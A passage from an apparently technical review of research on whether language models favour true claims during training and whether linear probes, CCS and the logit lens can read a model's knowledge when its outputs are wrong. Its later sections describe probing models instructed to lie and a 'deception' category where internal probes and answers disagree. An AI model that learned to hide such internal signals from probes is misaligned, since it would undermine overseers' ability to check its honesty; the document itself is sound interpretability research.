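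The share is also biased, because a model that can't do the mathematics gives some probability to wrong answers even if it never saw any in training. Krestnikov measured this with models trained only on correct solutions, which should score 100%. They scored 99.7% at 86 million parameters but 64.1% at 3.5 million. A low share in a small model can therefore mean that it lacks the skill to find the correct answer, not that it prefers falsehoods.

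### How strong the preference is

The table gives the results for random errors. The last column is for a second corpus, in which each problem appears only once, with either a correct or an incorrect solution.

| Parameters | Pair accuracy, main corpus | Share, main corpus | Share, second corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72% | 18.6% | 50.2% |
| 12 million | 84% | 31.6% | 57.6% |
| 26 million | 89% | 44.1% | 59.0% |
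| 86 million | 87% | 59.0% | 59.4% |

On the main corpus, only the largest of these models favours the correct solutions. Its share is 9 points above chance and its pair accuracy is 37 points above, so pair accuracy, the older measure, overstated the effect about fourfold. On the second corpus, models with 12 million parameters or more show the preference.

When the errors were coherent, the models gave the correct solution the higher probability on 43.5% to 48.8% of problems in the main corpus. The false solutions were slightly shorter, and a shorter text tends to get a higher probability because the model multiplies fewer character probabilities. When both solutions had the same length, the range was 46.7% to 49.3%. The models thus had almost no preference between a correct rule and a consistent false one.

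A perfect predictor of the corpus would score exactly 50%, because half the solutions in it are correct. The model's score of 59% shows that it predicts correct solutions better than errors, but it might not give correct solutions more than 50% of the total probability. For instance, a model could give 50% to the correct solution, 35% to the possible errors and 15% to text that the program would never generate. Its score would be 50/85, or about 59%. This advantage fits the argument from simplicity, which holds that scattered errors are hard to learn, but it is weaker than a preference for truth in the ordinary sense, and it might shrink in a model that learned the errors better.

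Krestnikov also had the models write their own solutions, always choosing the most probable next character. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of problems, compared with 35.6% for those trained with coherent errors. The smaller models also showed a gap. But this method works like the low-temperature vote among chess players, so a model that only copied frequencies would also write more correct solutions when the errors were random.

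### Errors that a model can learn to predict

A further experiment tested larger models on problems that were not in the training data, again comparing solutions of equal length. With random errors, the share was 56.8% for a model with 418 million parameters and 54.9% for one with 474 million, both using a newer network design called Qwen3. A model with 413 million parameters and the older GPT-2 design scored 51.2%, and only one of its two training runs showed a preference. Size alone doesn't determine whether the preference appears. With coherent errors, every model scored within about two and a half points of 50%.

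Krestnikov then made the errors predictable. Each false solution used one of ten numbers from a fixed table, and a digit in the problem determined which one. At 474 million parameters, the share of the correct solution fell from 54.9% with unpredictable errors to 43.4%. The data still contained many different errors, so the drop suggests that the models' advantage on correct solutions depends on whether they can predict the errors.

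The model still gave the correct solution 65.1% of the probability shared between it and the false solution that the digit selected, so the 43.4% does not show that the model preferred the false system. The 65.1% would have been about 50% if the model had fully learned how the digit selects the error, and 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or 91%, if it had learned only that there were ten equally likely errors. The model had apparently learned part of the pattern. When the choice of error depended on two or three digits, the pattern was harder to learn, and the correct solution's share against all possible errors rose back to about 50%. As Krestnikov points out, a share below 50% might also reflect lower confidence in the correct answer, and the two corpora contained different problems, so the models may not have been equally good at the mathematics.

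### When false answers are more common

When the errors are coherent, their frequency strongly affects which answer a model prefers. Models with 3.5 million parameters preferred the false system's answer in 72% of pairwise comparisons when that system made up 60% of the data, and in 90% when it made up 80%. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because each problem has only one false answer. These figures show how often the models preferred the false answer, not the probability they gave it. A model that copied frequencies perfectly would prefer the false answer in every pair once it was in the majority.

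Random errors have to be much more numerous to have the same effect. Krestnikov trained models with 86 million parameters on corpora with two or four random errors for each correct solution. Correct solutions made up 33% and 20% of the data, but the models assigned them 40.9% and 31.4% of the probability on problems where the solutions had equal length. The errors together still received more than half.

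It is less clear whether outside evidence can lead a model to favor correct answers over a coherent error. An earlier version of the preprint describes a test with the false rule a × b = a × (b − 1), in which some training examples compared the rule's predictions with observations. For 10 × 5, the rule predicts 40 items, but a count finds 50. Pair accuracy on plain problems stayed near 49%. The rule's prediction is always too low by a, so its errors are also predictable. Pair accuracy was no better, at 48.2%, when the examples gave each failed prediction a different excuse.

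In another experiment, the problems required the model to check results using a different area of mathematics. Pair accuracy rose from 47.2% to 70.9% at 3.5 million parameters and from 51.4% to 60.5% at 86 million. This might support the reply that a false rule is at a disadvantage when it has to fit everything else, but Krestnikov did not measure the share for these models, so the size of the preference is unknown.

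### Withdrawn claims and an exception

Three claims from earlier versions no longer stand:

1. *Two competing false rules are enough to restore a preference for truth.* Pair accuracy rose from 47% with one false rule to 78% with two and 88% with ten. The share was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten, so the extra rules had only divided the same probability among more wrong answers.
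2. *The preference grows as the false system takes more information to describe.* In a series of four conditions with increasingly complex false systems, the shares at 86 million parameters were 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%. An apparent correlation between preference and the size of the compressed text depended partly on the inflated pair accuracies.
3. *The preference for truth carries over to Wikipedia text.* When the errors were random substitutions of names, pair accuracy was about 70%. But there were so many possible substitutions that a model copying frequencies would have scored nearly 100%. The new measure doesn't work here either, because even models trained on unaltered paragraphs scored below 6% when they should have scored 100%.

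The exception is the first condition in the series of increasingly complex systems. It had a single false rule, so the correct solutions should have had no advantage, yet their share was above 50% at every size, from 62.6% at 3.5 million parameters to 55.6% at 86 million. Making a false rule consistent therefore does not always remove the advantage of correct solutions. This particular rule may have been harder to learn than the other coherent errors.

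After the withdrawals, the remaining evidence supports a contrast between errors a model can predict and errors it can't, but not a smooth relationship between preference and compressibility.

### Preferences between sources

In real text, conflicting claims usually come with clues about their source. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether models use such clues when they learn new facts. They wrote biographies of 1,000 fictional people, giving each person two conflicting sets of details, such as different birth dates and employers. Each set appeared in five texts, and the two sets were written in different styles. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on all the texts with the next-token objective, and checked which version the model assigned a higher probability. Chance level is 50%, because there were only two versions and they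 were equally common.

The model favoured newspaper style over novels in 63.9% of statements and over social media in 60.7%. It favoured correct spelling over poor spelling in 59.5%. It had no preference between newspapers and scientific reports. Phrasing the test statements like a novel did not remove the preference for newspapers, so the model was not simply matching the style of the test statements. In the Pythia family of base models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size and reached 77.3% at 6.9 billion parameters.

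Li and colleagues suggest that models learn which features indicate agreement with the rest of the data. To test this, they attributed the conflicting biographies to two groups of invented newspapers. For some of the people described, additional texts in a neutral style supported one group's version more often than the other's. The fine-tuned model then also favoured the better-supported group's version for people who had no additional texts. It could also learn to distinguish issues of one newspaper by whether their volume number was below or above 1,000.

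The same method could undo the preference for formality. When the additional texts supported newspapers and novels equally, the preference disappeared, and when they supported novels nine times out of ten, it reversed. A formal style therefore seems to serve as a sign that a text agrees with the majority, which indicates truth only if the majority is right. Because the people were fictional, neither version was true. Li and colleagues also note that they did not manipulate the pre-training data, so the explanation of where base models acquire the preference remains a hypothesis.

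Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that a fine-tuned Pythia model learned more from definitions with a "reliable" tag than from those with an "unreliable" one. They also varied how often the definitions with each tag were correct. When 95% of those with the reliable tag were correct and 95% of those with the unreliable tag were wrong, the model learned the false definitions with the reliable tag more than the correct ones with the unreliable tag. A model can thus learn errors from a mostly accurate source, even when other training examples contradict them. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets such results as the model inferring a source's reliability from facts spread across its training data.

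It is less clear what the model stores. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained linear probes to predict which tag an alias's definition had carried, using the model's activations while it answered questions about that alias. The probes failed in the standard version of the experiment but succeeded when the alias came before the tag. The model can therefore learn more from the reliable source without keeping a record of each claim's source that linear probes can detect.

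The difference may arise during training. The researchers found that the parameter changes for learning a definition with the reliable tag were more similar to those for answering questions about the same alias, so learning the definition would also improve the answers. If so, the model may store a claim from a distrusted source only more weakly, rather than storing it on equal terms or recording it as false. A very small model trained from scratch on lists of numbers showed the same preference for the reliable tag, though weakly, so the effect does not require pre-training on language.

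In the more recent *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 openly available models conflicting documents in the prompt, without training them further. The models preferred information attributed to governments or newspapers over information from individuals or social media, but here too, repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse this preference. The experiment tested how models use a prompt, not what they store.

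### From small models to large ones

Krestnikov's largest models have about 3 billion parameters and trained only briefly. The preference for correct answers also depended on the network design and, in the smaller models, on how often each problem appeared. Extrapolating a figure such as 59% to a large base model would be risky. The finding that consistent errors cancel this preference is better supported, because it held across sizes and designs with few exceptions. It also held for a model of 490 million parameters trained mostly on educational web pages, with contradictory mathematics making up 8% of the text.

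Some evidence suggests that larger text models can tolerate noise. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) describes GPT-2 models trained from scratch on about 9 billion tokens of web text, with varying proportions of incorrect data. As the proportion rose, the models became much worse at predicting the noisy training text but only slightly worse at predicting clean text, as expected if they learned the regularities and could not predict the noise. The models were not tested on choosing between a fact and a competing false claim, so the results don't show how they handle popular misconceptions.

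Arithmetic also favours correct answers more than most subjects do, because a few rules determine all of them. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the model has to rely on how often it has seen each version. The failed Wikipedia test does not settle whether models disfavour scattered errors about such facts for any reason beyond their lower frequency.

Krestnikov's problems are always clearly stated, and only the solutions contain errors. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) examines the opposite case, in which the inputs contain errors. It trained transformers to compute functions of strings of zeros and ones after flipping some of the input digits at random. The best predictor of the noisy data could then be simpler than the true function, and the transformers could fail to learn the true function. A bias toward simple functions can therefore lead a model to learn the wrong one even when the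 errors are random. Ordinary text has both kinds of error, since people misreport what they observed and draw wrong conclusions from it.

Large base models can also infer from the context who is writing, but models trained on Krestnikov's corpora could not. When the context doesn't indicate which solution will follow, a model should give each about half the probability, whether it stores both rules on equal terms or stores the correct rule and records the false one as an exception. The near-50% shares for coherent errors are therefore compatible with either representation.

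## What truth probes detect

Since both representations can produce the same output probabilities, researchers have to look inside the model to tell them apart. Much of the work on reading truth from activations builds on two methods, contrast-consistent search and mass-mean probing. In practice, they differ mainly in that only mass-mean probing needs statements labelled true or false.

### Contrast-consistent search

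Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a way to train a probe without labels, because human labels may be wrong or, for hard questions, unavailable. Their method relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For the question "Is the Earth round?", it works as follows:

1. The researcher writes a *contrast pair*, which consists of the question answered "Yes" ($x^+$) and the same question answered "No" ($x^-$), and records the model's activations for both texts.
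2. The researcher does the same for many other questions, then subtracts the average "Yes" activations from each "Yes" text and the average "No" activations from each "No" text.
3. A linear probe converts the result for each text into a probability $p$ that the text is true.
4. The researcher adjusts the probe to minimise a loss, averaged over all the questions.

The subtraction removes the difference between the words "Yes" and "No". Suppose one activation is 5 after "Yes" and −5 after "No", and another is 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. The pair about the Earth then has the activations (5, 1) and (−5, −1). If "Yes" is the right answer to half the questions, the "Yes" texts average (5, 0) and the "No" texts average (−5, 0). Subtracting these averages leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which differ only in the activation that tracks truth.

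The loss for each question is

$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+), p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term measures *consistency* and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second measures *confidence* and penalises a probe that makes the first term zero by outputting 0.5 every time.

| $p$ for "Yes" | $p$ for "No" | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
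| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last row has the same loss as the first, even though it labels the claim that the Earth is round as false. The method separates answers into two groups but does not identify which group is true. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues chose whichever labelling was more accurate on the test data, so no probe could score below 50%.

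Across ten datasets, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each option came up equally often, averaged 67.2%, and probes trained with labels averaged 83.7%. Most of the models had further training on labelled tasks. GPT-J was the only one trained purely to predict the next token. On GPT-J, the probes scored 61.7%, the model's own answers 56.0%, and probes trained with labels 78.1%.

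Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This barely affected most models, but UnifiedQA, a model fine-tuned for question answering, dropped from 80.4% to 70.9% of answers correct. The probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the model still seems to have represented the right answers despite the misleading context. However, correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models' answers, so the drop may have been caused by the unusual prompt rather than the false answers in it.

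### Mass-mean probing

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used labels and much simpler statements, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine". They studied the Llama 2 base models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. To find where these models might represent truth, they copied activations from a prompt that placed Toronto in Canada into one that placed Chicago in Canada. Copying the activations at the end of the statement, including its full stop, made the model more likely to call the false statement true. They trained their probes on activations from this region.

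A *mass-mean probe* uses the difference between the average activations of true and false statements:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top x)$$

where $x$ is a statement's activations after subtracting the overall average, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. For new statements from the same dataset as the training data, Marks and Tegmark used $\sigma(\theta^\top \Sigma^{-1} x)$ instead. The matrix $\Sigma$ records how activations vary among statements with the same truth value, and its inverse gives less weight to directions with a lot of such variation.

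The direction that best separates true from false statements may not be the one the model uses. Suppose truth adds (1, 0) to the activations and falsehood adds (−1, 0), while the topic adds $c \times (1, 1)$, where $c$ varies widely between statements. The direction (1, −1) separates the statements perfectly, because the topic cancels out. Logistic regression, a common way to train a linear probe, will tend towards this direction. But if the topics are the same on average for true and false statements, the difference between the mean activations of the two groups is (2, 0), which points in the truth direction.

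The probes transferred well between subjects in the two larger models. After training on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, every type of probe classified statements about Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy. In the 13-billion-parameter model, however, the direction that separated true from false "larger" statements was opposite to the one for "smaller" statements, while in the largest model the two kinds of statement shared a direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models may represent something less abstract than truth, such as how closely two terms are associated. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated both in the true statement "Beijing is in China" and in the false statement "Beijing is not in China". Training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer, as expected if it cancels out such features.

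*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) extends these tests to logical transformations and question answering, and compares several kinds of probe, including mass-mean probes, logistic regression and small neural networks. But *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* reports switching between truth and plausibility, so good transfer between simple facts doesn't guarantee good transfer to common misconceptions.

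### Changing the model's verdict

To test whether the model uses these directions, Marks and Tegmark added them to the activations for false Spanish translations and subtracted them for true ones. The model then had to label each statement "TRUE" or "FALSE". They measured the effect as a fraction of the normal gap between true and false statements. For example, if the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" is normally 0.8 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones, an intervention that raises the difference for false statements to 0.4 has an effect of 1.2 / 1.6, or 0.75.

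| Probe and training data | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean, cities and negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Logistic regression, cities and negations | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Contrast-consistent search, cities and negations | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Mass-mean, likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

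The mass-mean direction had a large effect even though its training data contained no Spanish. But the direction in the last row comes from text that makes no factual claims and differs only in whether its final token is likely or unlikely. It also had a considerable effect, although it predicted truth poorly on other datasets, possibly because truth and text probability were strongly correlated for the Spanish statements (r = 0.95). The intervention is therefore weaker evidence that the model represents truth specifically than the large effects suggest. It also changed the verdict the model gave when asked for one, but it might not change what the model writes for a mistaken speaker.

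### Truth, common belief or someone's opinion

A probe that works on uncontroversial facts could be detecting any of several properties:

| What the probe might detect | A test that would distinguish it from truth |
|---|---|
| How likely the wording is | "Paris is not in France", a likely continuation but false |
| What most texts say | A misconception that is more common than the correct account |
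| What a human would say | A question that the model can answer but no human can |
| What a speaker in the prompt says | A prompt in which the speaker is wrong |

Marks and Tegmark provide good evidence that truth probes don't just detect how probable a statement is as text. Among negated statements about cities, the true ones tended to be less probable (r = −0.63), and probes trained only on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets of this kind. But the probes could still be detecting agreement with what most texts say, because a model could compute what most texts say about Paris and reverse it when a statement contains "not". Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple statements can't separate truth from what is commonly believed.

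Burns guessed that current models represent something close to what a human would say is true, and that much more capable ones would also represent what is actually true. To separate the two, he proposed using questions that no human can answer. On these, a representation of human opinion should favor no answer, while a representation of the model's own view could strongly favor one. One objection is that people are often confident and wrong, so a representation of human opinion would also strongly favor an answer. Burns replied that researchers can choose questions on which people have no opinion. This seems reasonable, but it doesn't help with popular misconceptions.

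### Why consistency is not enough

A flat-Earther who says that the Earth is flat will also deny that it is round. A model of this person's opinions can therefore be as consistent as a model of the facts. Farquhar and colleagues proved a more general result, that contrast-consistent search can't distinguish truth from any other way of dividing questions into two groups. Let $h$ be 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, chosen arbitrarily. A probe that gives the "Yes" text the probability $h$ and the "No" text $1-h$ has a loss of

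$$\left[h - (1 - (1-h))\right]^2 + \min\{h, 1-h\}^2 = 0$$

This is the lowest possible loss, whatever $h$ means. They also proved that, under a version of the loss that treats high and low probabilities alike, any probe can be changed to give arbitrary answers without changing its loss. The change replaces $p$ with $1-p$ for both texts wherever the probe's answer differs from the desired one.

These proofs don't show that a linear probe can express every such division or that training would find it. But linearity alone may not rule out many of these divisions. Suppose a model stores ten unrelated facts in ten separate activations, each +1 for the right answer and −1 for the wrong one. A probe that gives each activation a weight of +1 or −1 always scores an answer and its opposite with opposite signs. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ such probes, and only one gets all ten facts right. Real models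 presumably have more structure, which could make some directions much easier to find than others.

Burns responds that a model will represent only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them all and pick out the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many more, because representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text. This disagreement matters for the choice between symmetric and asymmetric representations, because if a model stores many complete accounts, researchers can't use consistency to choose among them.

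### Probes that followed Alice

Farquhar and colleagues then tested what unsupervised methods detect in practice, mainly in the 70-billion-parameter base model Chinchilla. In one experiment, the probes were supposed to detect whether film reviews were positive, but they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes trained by contrast-consistent search instead detected the added word perfectly.

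In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave a randomly chosen opinion from her on each review. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, showed a similar pattern, but the result was clear only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically. The activations formed large groups by Alice's opinion and smaller groups by sentiment within them, so they still contained information about the review. Probes trained with labels also worked well throughout the experiments. The failure was therefore in the unsupervised search, and does not show that Alice's opinion had replaced the right answer inside the model.

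These probes may not have represented Alice's opinion. Each text gave her verdict, "positive" or "negative", and ended with one of those words as a proposed answer. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a feature detecting only whether the two words matched would give the same results.

Another experiment avoided this problem by leaving out Alice's opinion of the final example. The task was to classify the topic of a text, and earlier examples showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. On texts about companies, almost half the probes from contrast-consistent search gave Alice's wrong answer and the rest gave the correct one, although the probes differed only in their random starting values. Other unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct answer. Alice got these questions wrong on purpose, not by mistake, and with only two possible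 answers, hers was the opposite of the correct one. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model stored her view as a separate account.

On *TruthfulQA*, instructing Chinchilla to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths also improved the probes' accuracy, with or without a professor as the speaker. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a detector of knowledge shouldn't depend on such details of the prompt. But the instruction may change which account is most prominent in the activations, as one might expect if context selects between accounts.

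These results suggest that the consistency condition contributes little to the method's success. Burns and colleagues got 70.1% accuracy by taking the direction along which the contrast pairs vary most, with no condition on probabilities, compared with 71.2% for the full method. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the texts, "Yes" versus "No", but that the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

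### Why probes and answers disagree

When a probe gives the right answer and the model the wrong one, it is tempting to conclude that the model knows better. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, distinguished three kinds of disagreement:

| Kind of disagreement | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Uncertain | Confident and wrong |
| "Deception" | Confident and right | Confident and wrong |
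| Heterogeneity | Better on some questions | Better on others |

"Deception" is in quotation marks because the term isn't meant to imply that the model intends to deceive. It is the only category that fits the idea that the model clearly represents the right answer while producing a wrong one. In a case of confabulation, for example, the probe might assign a probability of 55% to the right answer while the model assigns 90% to the wrong one. The probe would count as correct, but its result would be weak evidence that the model knew the answer.

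Liu and colleagues tested two base models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions and factual claims. Probes trained with labels were more accurate than the models' answers for both models on all three sets. With GPT-J, the margin ranged from 0.7 percentage points on general yes-or-no questions to 20.6 on CREAK, a collection of true and false claims. The probes were also better calibrated, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. Most disagreements between probes and answers were confabulation or heterogeneity. Only CREAK had a significant number of "deception" cases, and the probes also made many errors there. GPT-J's answers to CREAK were right only 50.4% of the time, and the researchers think a better prompt would probably have changed the results.

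Some of the probes' advantage came from training on many labelled examples, whereas the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its answers became more accurate than the original model's probes on two of the three datasets. The answers also contained information that the probes had missed, since combining the two improved on the probe alone in four of the six cases. On science questions, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 88.6% with the probe to 90.5% with both. A gap between probe and answer therefore does not by itself show that a base model stores the truth and suppresses it when imitating a speaker.

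### Can a base model have beliefs?

Even a probe that tracked truth perfectly would not settle whether the model believes the statements the probe classifies as true. *Are language models rational?* accepts that a base model may represent the world, but argues that these representations aren't beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are a head chef when you aren't. The function of a base model's internal states is to help predict text, so if a simple but false picture of the world predicted text best, the states that made up this picture would not be defective. Even an accurate world model would therefore not consist of beliefs, because its accuracy would only be a means to better prediction.

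The paper allows that models can acquire beliefs in other ways. Human ratings can reward truthful answers, a camera can connect a model to its surroundings, or developers can choose training text for its truth. But the paper notes that human ratings reward what the raters believe to be true.

For models that do have beliefs, the paper defines the strength of a belief $p$ by how the model answers the question "Is it the case that $p$?":

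$$\text{strength} = \frac{P(\text{assent})}{P(\text{assent}) + P(\text{dissent})}$$

If the model gives "yes" and similar answers a probability of 0.3, and "no" and similar answers 0.1, the strength is 0.75. By this measure, a model that said "no" to everything would count as disbelieving both a statement and its negation, even if a probe could distinguish the true one. The two base models in *Represented but misread* come close to this case, since they answered "False" almost every time. Whether a model's beliefs are coherent can therefore depend on whether we examine its answers or its activations. The paper argues that base models need not be coherent anyway, because they learn from text that is itself incoherent.

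The best reply is that parts of a system can have a different standard from the goal of the whole. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, not for truth, yet a person who believes something false is still mistaken. Similarly, a truth signal in a base model may reduce the prediction loss only because it distinguishes true claims from false ones. If the signal then marks "The capital of France is Paris" as false, it fails at the task training favoured it for. Farquhar and colleagues take a more practical view. They hold that something in the model's parameters produces consistently successful predictions, and they want to access it, whatever it is called.

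The reply works best where text depends on facts that writers can't change, such as who won an election, and is weaker for errors that most writers share. If every writer in a corpus places the Earth at the centre of the universe, a signal that marks this as true could help prediction as much as a signal for truth would in other corpora. Someone who argues that base models have beliefs would have to show that the signal's function was still to track the Earth's position rather than what writers said about it.

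## Whether facts stay readable when the model speaks for someone mistaken

Testing whether a model keeps the facts separate from a speaker's errors requires applying a truth probe while the model predicts someone who gets the facts wrong. To do this, Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models on 12 datasets in which Alice answers correctly and Bob makes systematic errors. In the addition task, Alice accepts 57 as the sum of 23 and 34, Bob accepts 67, and both reject 58.

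### Alice's answers in Bob's prompts

Such a model could handle the two sets of answers in three ways. It could compute only the answer that the current speaker will give, it could compute both answers whoever is speaking, or it could work out the correct answer every time and alter it when the speaker is Bob. Mallen and colleagues treat these as rival hypotheses, and each predicts a different pattern of successful probes:

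| Hypothesis | Can a probe read the correct answer in Bob's prompts? | Can a probe read Bob's answer in Alice's prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the current speaker's answer | No | No |
| Both answers in every prompt | Yes | Yes |
| One central account, altered to suit the speaker | Yes, at least before the alteration | No |

Only the last of these is an asymmetric representation. The other two treat Alice and Bob alike.

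A probe trained on Alice's prompts could learn to detect either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, because the two are the same for Alice and differ only in Bob's prompts. When Mallen and colleagues applied linear probes trained on Alice's prompts to Bob's, the probes usually tracked the correct answer regardless of the model's output, especially in the middle layers. The late layers prepare the output, so a probe trained on them is presumably more likely to detect the model's upcoming answer.

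The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap in AUC between truthful and untruthful contexts. For example, if the model's own answers had an AUC of 0.95 in Alice's prompts and 0.35 in Bob's, measured against the correct answers, this probe would have an AUC of about 0.88 in Bob's prompts. On questions harder than those used to train the probe, the method recovered 75% of the gap. This test is more demanding because a probe can succeed on easy questions by detecting features that don't extend to hard ones.

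These results suggest that the model doesn't compute only the current speaker's answer. They are consistent with it always computing both the correct answer and the mistaken one, as the arithmetic models of Joshi and colleagues apparently did.

Fine-tuning may also have created the pattern that the probes found. Before fine-tuning, the model had learned arithmetic and capital cities from a huge amount of text. A short period of further training can teach it Bob's errors with the least change by leaving the existing computation alone and adding a step near the end. The correct answer would then stay readable because the model learned it first, not because it is correct. If a model had learned Bob's arithmetic in pre-training and Alice's in fine-tuning, Bob's answers might stay readable in every prompt instead.

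### Wrong examples in the prompt

Researchers can avoid fine-tuning by putting the errors in the prompt. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) did this in *Overthinking the Truth* with eight base models, including GPT-J, Llama 2 and four sizes of Pythia, and with instruction-tuned versions of three base models. Each prompt contained up to 40 examples of a classification task, such as judging the sentiment of financial news. To make the errors coherent, they permuted the labels in all of a wrong prompt's examples by the same rule, so that every positive sentence might be labelled "neutral".

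GPT-J's accuracy was 28 percentage points lower after 40 wrong examples than after 40 correct ones. Random labels lowered it by only 15 points. On tasks with more than two labels, the model also became about twice as likely to choose the label given by the false rule, so it was following the rule rather than just making random errors.

Halawi and colleagues then looked at how the answer developed from layer to layer. The *logit lens* takes the calculation that turns the last layer's activations into scores for the next token and applies it to an earlier layer, $\ell$:

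$$\text{scores}_\ell = W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activations at layer $\ell$, LayerNorm rescales them, and the matrix $W_U$ converts them into one score per token. The result is the answer the model would give if it stopped at layer $\ell$. A correct answer from the logit lens is stronger evidence than a successful probe, because the lens needs no trained classifier. The information must already lie along directions the model uses to choose its words.

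In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the examples in the prompt were correct or wrong. It then diverged sharply at what Halawi and colleagues call the *critical layers*, rising with correct examples and falling with wrong ones. These were between layers 13 and 14 of 28 in GPT-J on all but two of the datasets, at layer 9 in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama 2. Skipping the late layers should therefore make the model more accurate after wrong examples. The table gives average accuracy over 14 datasets for three of the base models.

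| Model | Wrong examples, all layers | Wrong examples, late layers removed | Correct examples, all layers | Correct examples, late layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

Removing the late layers closed about 42% of the gap between correct and wrong prompts in GPT-J, but only about 2% in GPT-NeoX, where the improvement was smaller than the standard error. Llama 2 did better at layer 19 than at its last layer on all 14 datasets. The effect is consistent in direction but varies widely in size. Halawi and colleagues also found that stopping at the critical layer improved accuracy on most datasets when the examples were correct, so late layers can hurt performance for reasons unrelated to falsehood.

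### The heads that copy the error

Each layer's attention mechanism is made up of several *attention heads*. Removing only the late attention heads from GPT-J helped as much as removing the late layers entirely, while removing the other late components made little difference. This suggested that some heads were copying wrong labels from the examples. In one toy task, the prompt labelled "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" as sports. When the model reached "beet", one late head attended to the word "sport" after each of the other vegetables.

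Halawi and colleagues scored every attention head by how much more it attended to labels of examples from the same class than to other labels. They call heads that attend this way and promote the wrong label *false induction heads*. They used only the toy task to pick the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, and set their outputs to zero. This reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with wrong ones by an average of 38.9% over the 14 real datasets, and hardly changed accuracy after correct examples. Removing five random heads barely improved accuracy after wrong examples. On the toy task, the five heads raised the wrong label's score by 6.5 more than the correct label's, while the average difference for random heads was near zero.

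The model might treat the wrong labels as a code in which "negative" means a positive review. To test this, the researchers replaced "positive" and "negative" in one dataset with "A" and "B". Accuracy again fell in the late layers, but the early layers no longer did better than chance, so the ordinary meanings of the words had contributed to the early layers' correct answers.

This is evidence that base models compute the usual answer first and depart from it later, as an asymmetric representation predicts. But the false rule, that positive reviews are negative, existed only in the prompt. The model had to pick it up from the examples, so its early layers could produce only the usual answer. A flat-Earther's explanations do occur in the training text, so a model might retrieve them in the same early and middle layers where it retrieves astronomy, without copying from the prompt in later layers.

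The prompts also may not represent a mistaken speaker. Someone who labels 40 positive reviews "negative" could be following strange instructions or filling in the wrong column. Halawi and colleagues defend the setting by noting that people often make systematic errors, as when an inexperienced programmer keeps using the wrong name for a function. The comparison is fair for consistent errors, but the model can work out a review's sentiment from the prompt, as it can with a chess position, and doesn't have to recall it.

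### Two kinds of false claim

Experiments that instruct a model to lie are hard to interpret as evidence about mistaken speakers. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), probes could predict the "True" or "False" answers of two instruction-tuned models under all three instructions tested. Accuracy peaked around layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B. The paper takes this to mean that the models preserve the facts and later layers reverse the answer. But when the only answers are true and false, a lie is the opposite of the fact, so a probe that predicts the lie also detects the fact.

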